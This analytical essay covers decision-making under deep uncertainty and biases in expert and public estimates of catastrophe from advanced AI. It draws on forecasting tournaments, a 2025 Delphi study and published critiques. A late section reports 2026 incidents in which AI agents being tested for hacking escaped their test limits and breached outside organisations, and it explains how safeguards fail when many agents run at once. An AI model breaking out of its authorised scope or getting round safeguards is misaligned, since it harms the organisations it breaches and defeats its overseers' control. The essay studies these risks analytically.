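One argument for robust satisficing treats each probability in the range as a voter. Starr's rule is then like an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one candidate. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the combined policy comes in two versions and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30 per cent and the tax alone wins. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so similar policies needn't take votes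 from each other. This matters for planning because analysts can divide a policy into as many versions as they like.

The argument works only if the standard is fixed. If "good enough" means low regret, as it usually does in robust decision making, adding an option can again change which of the others ranks first. Mogensen and Thorstad think an absolute standard also suits catastrophes better. It would be a catastrophe if the planet became uninhabitable, even if nobody could have prevented it and there was therefore no reason for regret.

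They draw no firm conclusion about the rule. Approval voting may be better than ordinary voting, but some other method may be better still. Nobody has yet seen how decisions made with these methods turn out over centuries, so the case rests mostly on intuition. One argument, which they aren't sure they would endorse, would make the rule especially useful for unforeseen dangers. If an option does tolerably in every future people have imagined, it may also be more likely to survive the ones they haven't. A general reserve of food would support this argument because it helps after almost any disaster, but a dam designed to withstand every known cause of failure might still fail from an unknown one.

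### Precaution reserved for catastrophes

Under the mild precautionary principle that governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Banning a technology is also risky, because people may die for lack of a medicine or a crop, or use something more dangerous instead. A principle that prohibits any action that might cause serious harm would therefore prohibit the ban too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because some risks come to mind more easily than others.

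Defenders of the principle can limit it to cases where extreme caution makes sense. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a version in 2006, using John Rawls's conditions for maximin. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what that option guarantees, and would face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner also required the dangers to be realistic. Sunstein's own "anti-catastrophe principle", in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is similarly limited to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities, and he wants governments to consider what the precautions cost.

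Under Gardiner's version, the regulator shouldn't automatically halt. If the 70 points from a harmless technology would cure a common disease, she cares a lot about gains above zero. She might also find a loss of 200 painful but acceptable. Then only "proceed" has an unacceptable outcome, and the principle gives her no reason to reject "limits".

The condition that dangers be realistic is harder to apply. If "realistic" means "probable enough", applying the principle requires the probabilities that are supposed to be missing. Gardiner's defenders can answer that people may know a danger is credible without knowing its probability, for example because they understand how it could happen. That is a good answer for an identified danger, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, but nobody can describe how an unforeseen danger would happen.

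The regulator's table also gives "halt" a zero in every column, which assumes that halting is perfectly safe. Suppose there is a fourth possibility, a catastrophe that the technology would have prevented. "Proceed" then pays 100, "limits" pays −200 because the technology arrives too late to prevent all the damage, and "halt" pays −1,000. Maximin now chooses "limits", since its worst outcome is −200 and the other two risk −1,000. Minimax regret also moves from "halt" to "limits", so both rules had recommended halting only because the original table omitted this catastrophe.

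Precautions can have unlisted dangers as well as known ones. Solar geoengineering, for example, is a precaution against warming. A moratorium might drive research into secret laboratories or leave a country without a technique it later needs. The comparison needs to include the dangers of precautions as well as those of going ahead, whichever are larger.

### The dismal theorem

Expected utility can itself lead to extreme caution. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman called his version of this result the "dismal theorem". The theorem concerns a society that doesn't know how widely its possible futures vary. The argument has five steps.

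1. Let *C* be future living standards after subtracting the damage from climate change, with today's at 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and Weitzman sets its value at *C*^(−η). With η = 2, which he finds plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much if living standards halve, and 10,000 times as much if they fall to 1 per cent.
2. Society asks how much it would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future. The answer is proportional to the average of *C*^(−η) over all possible futures. If *x* measures the fall in living standards on a logarithmic scale, this value is *e*^(η*x*), which grows exponentially as the disaster gets worse.
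3. If *x* follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the average is finite. Disasters become rare faster than they become terrible.
4. In reality, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Allowing for their uncertainty replaces the bell curve with a curve that has a "fat tail", meaning that extreme events are more likely. Their probability now shrinks only as a power of *x*.
5. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the average is infinite. This remains true for any finite amount of data.

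For example, suppose the tail shrinks with the fourth power of *x*. If *x* doubles from 5 to 10, the probability density falls to a sixteenth, but with η = 2 the value of an extra unit rises from about 22,000 to 485 million. The worst futures therefore dominate the average, however unlikely they are.

Weitzman knew that no society would pay an infinite amount, so he made the answer finite by assuming that living standards can't fall below a level he likened to death. That level depends on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing everything. For an individual, a typical estimate values a life at about 100 times yearly consumption, so someone would want roughly 1 per cent more consumption in return for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The figure for civilisation is presumably larger, but nobody knows by how much, and the answer depends on it.

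| Value of avoiding the loss of everything, as a multiple of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of it |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The middle row is Weitzman's example, and the other rows use the same formula. More data would improve the probability estimates, but even with a great deal more, the answer would still be sensitive to very large values in the first column.

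He thought climate change might be such a case. From 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils, he estimated about a 5 per cent chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C. He called these figures wildly uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed its estimate, and in 2021 gave a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, although this leaves out some of the slow effects he included.

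The Yale economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), and most fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One condition is that losing the last bit of consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10 to the power of a million chance of hitting Earth. Nordhaus thinks real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when preventing it is extremely expensive.

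He also shows that a fat tail isn't always enough to make the average in Weitzman's second step infinite. Suppose that, near zero, the probability density of a consumption level *c* shrinks like *c* to the power of *k*. The average is then finite if *k* is greater than η − 1, so when η = 2, any *k* above 1 is enough. This tail is milder than Weitzman's, because it applies to consumption itself and his applies to its logarithm. Nordhaus looked at past collapses in consumption and found no tail fat enough to trigger the theorem. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it comes from economies that recovered, so it is weak evidence about a disaster unlike any in the record.

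His best objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show that any particular action would reduce it. If no policy could stop the very worst asteroids, they would make the expected loss enormous without affecting what anyone should do. The worst outcomes should affect the choice of policy only if some policy would change how likely or how severe they are.

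In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that he cared more about the underlying idea than the mathematics. Carbon dioxide in the air had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years. By the time he wrote, it had reached 385, after rising by 25 in ten years. A rise of that size had never before taken less than a thousand years. He thought economists couldn't predict the damage from such a jump by extending a curve fitted to mild warming. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his climate models. If it gives absurd results in extreme cases, those models may be unreliable there too.

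Nordhaus seems right that the theorem can't determine how much to spend, and Weitzman seems right that leaving out the tail is itself a decision. The regulator has the same problem, because she has no more basis for her −1,000, the size of a harm she can't describe, than for its probability. If the unlisted catastrophe under "proceed" were ten times worse, at −10,000, she should switch to "limits" at a probability of 0.26 per cent instead of 3.1 per cent.

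### Harms that anyone can imagine

Weitzman asked whether his own principle would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. It could, because anyone can imagine that a new vaccine, a new bridge or a change in the tax code might lead to disaster in a way nobody has foreseen. Ord and colleagues' answer about dropping a pencil applies here too. Not acting might also lead to disaster in an unforeseen way, so the bare possibility is no reason to choose one over the other.

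Suppose the regulator decides that halting could also cause an unlisted catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000. If the catastrophe has the same chance *p* under both options, "proceed" beats "halt" by 94 − 100*p*, which is positive for any *p* up to 90 per cent, the highest value possible in her table. Unlisted dangers favour halting only if she has reason to think they are more likely, or worse, when she proceeds.

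She may find that reason in features of the options, though not in the details of the danger. Weitzman looked for one by comparing climate change with genetically modified crops. Countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature, and the survivors are hard to displace, so he thought a modified crop was unlikely to overrun wild plants. Nothing comparable had tested the atmosphere's response to so much carbon dioxide so quickly. He admitted that his judgement might be "little more than raw intuition", and a biologist could object that engineers can now build combinations that evolution would never have reached. But the two sides could investigate that disagreement.

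The same demand applies to "limits", which did well under many of the rules because it reduces the loss in the table from 1,000 to 200. If the limits made no difference to the unlisted catastrophe, "proceed" would be better than "limits" at every chance in the regulator's range, and she would halt under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. So she needs a reason to believe that her limits would work against a danger she can't name. Working on a small scale helps if the damage is proportional to the scale, and being able to stop helps if the damage builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. A much larger exclusion zone around Castle Bravo would have protected the Japanese fishermen even though nobody had thought of the lithium-7 reaction, but it would have been useless against an explosion that ignited the atmosphere.

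## Whether these distortions affect estimates of catastrophe from advanced AI

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, either because people use it to make weapons or because AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones and nobody can stop them. No such catastrophe has happened, so every published estimate of the risk depends heavily on judgement. The errors that distort people's judgements of floods and rockets could distort these estimates too, but people disagree about whether they would make the estimates too high or too low.

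### Too low or too high

Yudkowsky suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it. In a 2025 review of human biases in AI safety, Davies and Roy-Stang extend this point to developers and policymakers, who may plan only for the harms that come to mind first. For example, a team that fixes a product's obvious faults before launch may set safety goals too narrow to cover less obvious ones.

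The list of routes to disaster is also incomplete. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published scenarios tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually leave out part of the chain between the hazard and the harm. Even Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios" (CityNews, *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk*, 2026). In the experiment with the invented disease, students who tried to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms rated their risk lower. If people judge AI risk the same way, their estimates will be too low.

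Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, told the same reporters that the doomsday arguments are "sci-fi" and appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He said AI companies find them tempting because they help with recruitment. On this view, estimates are too high because detailed or fictional scenarios feel likelier than they are, and because the people who find them convincing then work in the field and answer the surveys.

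Coxon and Guerrero-Saade could both be right, but only about different people, since a story can hardly be both too difficult to tell and too enticing for the same audience. A politician may hear nothing concrete and remain unconcerned, while a young engineer who has read a lot of science fiction fills in the details himself.

The lack of a detailed story is stronger evidence of safety if a real danger would be easy to describe. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, then learns that nobody can spell out how it would happen. If she thinks a real danger would be this hard to describe 80 per cent of the time, and an imaginary one always would be, her estimate should fall only to about 8 per cent. If a real danger would be this hard to describe only 20 per cent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. The ozone layer case slightly favours the first assumption,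 because Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine was dangerous without being able to describe the hole over Antarctica, although they could point to a chemical reaction.

### A tournament in 2022

The largest attempt to compare estimates ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They estimated various risks, exchanged arguments, and could earn money for persuading each other.

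The table gives median answers for the period to 2100. The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the third from a reader's comment beneath it. The last comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A "catastrophe" here is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

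| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The Institute reported that, in percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. But the ratio between their extinction estimates is almost the same for both risks. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how easily any disaster could kill everyone. The estimates of Ord and of Pamlin and Armstrong differed in a similar way. A distortion specific to AI, such as one caused by enjoying films about robots, can't explain much of a gap that is about as wide for nuclear war.

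The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Those two figures differ by a factor of 48, while the medians of the two groups differ by a factor of eight.

Some evidence suggests that the experts were an unusual sample. About 42 per cent of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, according to a passage one reader quotes from the full report. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are probably open to unorthodox ideas in general. This is evidence that selection happened, but it doesn't establish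 how much selection changed the estimates, because people may have joined the movement after concluding that the risk was high.

Argument changed few minds during the tournament. Yet the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, but drew very different conclusions about the rest of the century. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12 per cent.

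### Progress is not the same as harm

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level that AI systems reached on four tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
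|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would make them about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because faster general progress in AI probably caused all four. The evidence is therefore closer to one surprise than to four, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

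The experts' greater accuracy on AI may not extend to their forecasts of extinction. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts overestimated its progress by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps the experts expected more change in everything, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in either group did no better than simply predicting no change.

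The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

Errors in forecasting AI progress need not produce large errors in forecasting harm. The chance that advanced AI causes extinction by 2100 is the chance that it arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38 per cent by giving arrival a 50 per cent chance and extinction after arrival a 0.76 per cent chance. If she raises the chance of arrival to 95 per cent because of the recent surprises, her total rises only to 0.72 per cent. To reach the experts' 3 per cent, she would also have to raise her estimate of the chance of extinction after arrival. Test scores are weak evidence about that chance, though they have some bearing on it because faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

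The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check the next group of questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. This question is again about what AI can do. Nobody can check the forecasts of extinction in the same way, so the clearest error in the record is about AI progress.

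### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question can greatly distort estimates of extinction risk. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that this happens because people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, but see long odds in connection with lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in 10 million" when asked for odds.

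One reader suggested that the examples of very unlikely events given with the odds question might have lowered the answers more than the change of format did. Similarly, in the study of causes of death, giving people a different reference number changed their estimates for most causes.

The public's absolute figures mean very little. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 and found that the most common answer was around 1 per cent, but the median was around 15 per cent. Because a change of wording can move such answers by a factor of a million, the median is not good evidence of widespread alarm.

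The effect on experts is much less certain. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their median for AI would fall from 3 per cent to 1 in 3,300. The tournament didn't test this, although giving half of the participants each format would have been easy.

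The format could also bias answers downwards, because someone who sees a row of lottery odds may feel that "1 in 50" sounds hysterical. The survey shows that at least one of the two formats is badly misleading, but not which one.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of much AI forecasting, conclude from such evidence that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They say a forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. She can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. She can calculate from a theory, as astronomers partly do with asteroids. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because her earlier forecasts were good.

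Some critics argue that past events, theory and forecasters' track records can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI. No past event is similar enough, since neither the extinction of animals nor the industrial revolution shows whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. No theory predicts how technology and governments will develop. And a forecaster's good record on elections is no evidence of skill at judging something so different.

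People who run forecasting tournaments support the third point. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that tournaments suit existential risk poorly because the results come too slowly and nobody has found good substitutes for those results. When Taleb and others criticised superforecasting as a way of measuring extreme risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that superforecasting had never been meant for that purpose.

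Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it accurately and one who never reports less than 1 per cent. They calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the accurate forecaster scored higher.

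That number is so large because in their example the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and about 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. A forecaster who gives 1 per cent to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If none does, she was either too pessimistic or unlucky, since the chance of that result would be only about 1 in 20 if her forecasts were right. So people can test forecasts of rare events in general. The argument is stronger for forecasts of extinction, which can't be tested this way because there aren't 300 comparable cases.

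Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Scoring methods may also raise estimates. Under the one they discuss, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose an estimate near the top of her range.

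The last reason is weaker than the others. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 per cent, her best score comes from reporting the average, about 5 per cent. That is near the top of her range on a logarithmic scale, but it isn't an exaggeration, because she would need the same figure to calculate an expected loss. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates multiplied a chain of uncertain probabilities and gave 1.6 per cent as his best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The average can indeed lie far above the typical value, but someone deciding how much to spend on prevention still has to take account of the bad cases that raise it.

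Narayanan and Kapoor discuss reasons for underestimation only in a footnote to their essay. They find these reasons less persuasive than the reasons for exaggeration, and consider them beside the point because people who want to restrict AI development bear the burden of proof. That burden is a reasonable standard for when a government may limit people's freedom, but it does not help to decide whether the estimates are too high or too low, which requires weighing the reasons for both errors. Narayanan and Kapoor also advise giving the superforecasters' figures more weight than the experts', arguing that experts usually forecast worse. But the two groups later proved about equally accurate on the tournament questions with known answers.

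Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse, but one reader replied that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. A planner who used robust satisficing would require policies to help in both cases.

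*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold people accountable, because over time everyone can see who predicts AI progress well. That is a good argument for publishing forecasts about progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support. The argument is weaker for forecasts of extinction, because accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to how worried people were.

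In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that governments should aim for resilience, meaning the ability to limit and recover from many kinds of harm, instead of trying to control a hypothetical superintelligence. Governments can pursue resilience without a precise probability of catastrophe, but how much they should spend on it, and whether it would be enough, still depend on how likely the worst cases are. A government that relies on recovery has in effect judged that an unrecoverable disaster is improbable.

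### Twenty-four ways to reach 10 per cent

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), shows how dividing a risk into categories can affect its assessment. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It covered 24 categories of risk, and each expert judged only the categories they knew about.

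For each category, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fall to about 12 per cent, but every category stays above 5 per cent.

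For these figures, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy, so they don't measure existential risk. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people.

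Adding up 18 figures of at least 10 per cent gives at least 180 per cent, which is impossible for a probability. Treating the categories as independent gives an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. If every catastrophe in the other categories would also count under dangerous capabilities, the chance is 21.5 per cent. The study's results are compatible with both 85 and 21.5 per cent, because nobody asked the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe.

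Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen. The outcomes are probably correlated, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both of the leading categories. A press release carried by GlobeNewswire (2026) repeats the warning but also quotes Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, who found it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw such risks "across so many areas". The number of areas is worrying only to the extent that they are separate dangers. If the same risks had been divided into 50 categories, even more categories might have passed 10 per cent.

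The way the experts gave their answers may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread her points evenly over the five levels, which puts 20 per cent on catastrophe. If a quarter of a panel did this and everyone else answered zero, the average would be 5 per cent. A few high answers can also raise an average. If nine experts in ten say 2 per cent and the tenth says 82, the average is 10 per cent, although the median is 2. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, so one or both of these effects may have occurred.

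The experts were also partly self-selected. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, of whom 163 took part, and others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-selected participants may be more worried than experts in general, particularly about the risks they specialise in.

All of these effects would make the estimates too high, but the list of risks could also be too short. It has no catch-all entry, and it comes from a catalogue of about 1,700 risks that other researchers had already recorded. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that many of the risks in the catalogue don't fit neatly into any one category, and expect most real disasters to combine several categories. A disaster that begins with a hacker, spreads because companies are racing each other and ends in a war could therefore fall under three headings or none. Touzet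 and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such links between events.

The unpacking effect is an obvious possible explanation here, but we can't confirm it from the study. To test it, researchers would need to ask a second panel of similar experts only how likely AI is to cause at least one catastrophe of this size by 2030. If their answer were well below what the separate figures imply after allowing for overlap, that would show that dividing the risk into categories had inflated the estimates.

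### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026, several incidents made it possible to compare written predictions with events. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, with the earliest breach in April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

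Researchers had broadly predicted this, and anyone who dismissed all talk of AI acting outside its authority as science fiction was wrong on that point. Grey and Segerie's September 2025 report describes systems that satisfy the letter of their instructions in ways nobody intended, and mentions dangers from unexpected interactions between AI systems. The experts in the Delphi study read a definition of dangerous capabilities that included hacking and a system's awareness of its own situation.

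The developers still seem to have been surprised, and the dates are the best evidence. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's earliest breach took place more than three months before the company disclosed it. Both companies already knew that a system trained to hack should be kept away from real targets, and they took that precaution, but it failed.

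An analyst who tests agents one at a time can judge a safeguard reliable even though it would fail when a developer runs many at once. Suppose the tests show that the safeguard is 99.9 per cent reliable, so each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around it. If a developer runs 1,000 agents and they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If that agent can then tell the others how it did so, the safeguard fails for all of them.

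The incidents' implications for catastrophe are less clear. They are evidence that capable systems can act outside their limits and that their developers may not notice for days or longer, but breaking into a few organisations falls far short of seizing power. Showing that earlier estimates were too low would require dated, probabilistic forecasts of incidents like these, including forecasts of incidents that never happened. Without such forecasts, hindsight bias will make it easy for worried people to believe they predicted the attack and for sceptics to believe they always expected that sort of accident.

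### The evidence for each distortion

Some of these distortions have much more evidence connecting them to AI than others do. The table separates those that researchers have observed in judgements about AI from those they have observed only elsewhere.

| Possible distortion | Likely effect on estimates of catastrophe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting too little AI progress | Too low, by an uncertain amount | Shown in AI forecasts, but only for progress |
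| Question format | Either way | Shown for extinction estimates by the public; untested in experts |
| Self-selected forecasters | Probably too high | Selection shown; its effect on the estimates unmeasured |
| No past case to remember | Too low | Plausible by analogy with floods |
| A danger that is hard to picture | Too low | Plausible by analogy with the invented disease |
| Detailed or fictional stories | Too high | Plausible by analogy with the Polish invasion |
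| Dividing the risk into many categories | Too high | Plausible by analogy with fault trees |
| Routes that nobody has listed | Too low | Plausible from history; size unknown |
| Hindsight after the 2026 incidents | Either way | Untested |

The conjunction fallacy is one of the better analogies, because it appeared among professional forecasters judging a possible war, which is fairly close to what AI forecasters do. The invented disease is a much weaker one. Neither side can rely much on news coverage, because the findings about dramatic deaths have replicated poorly. Davies and Roy-Stang point out that repetition could make AI seem more dangerous or less, because people see both headlines about extinction and advertisements that call AI products safe.

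Counting the rows that point each way would be misleading, since one large distortion could outweigh all the others. The sizes of the distortions are mostly unknown, but researchers could measure several of them. They could recruit a few hundred AI experts and randomly vary whether the question asks for odds or a percentage, whether it names one risk or 24, and whether the experts first read a detailed story. The results would show how much an expert's estimate of 3 per cent depends on how the question is asked, though not the true probability of a catastrophe.
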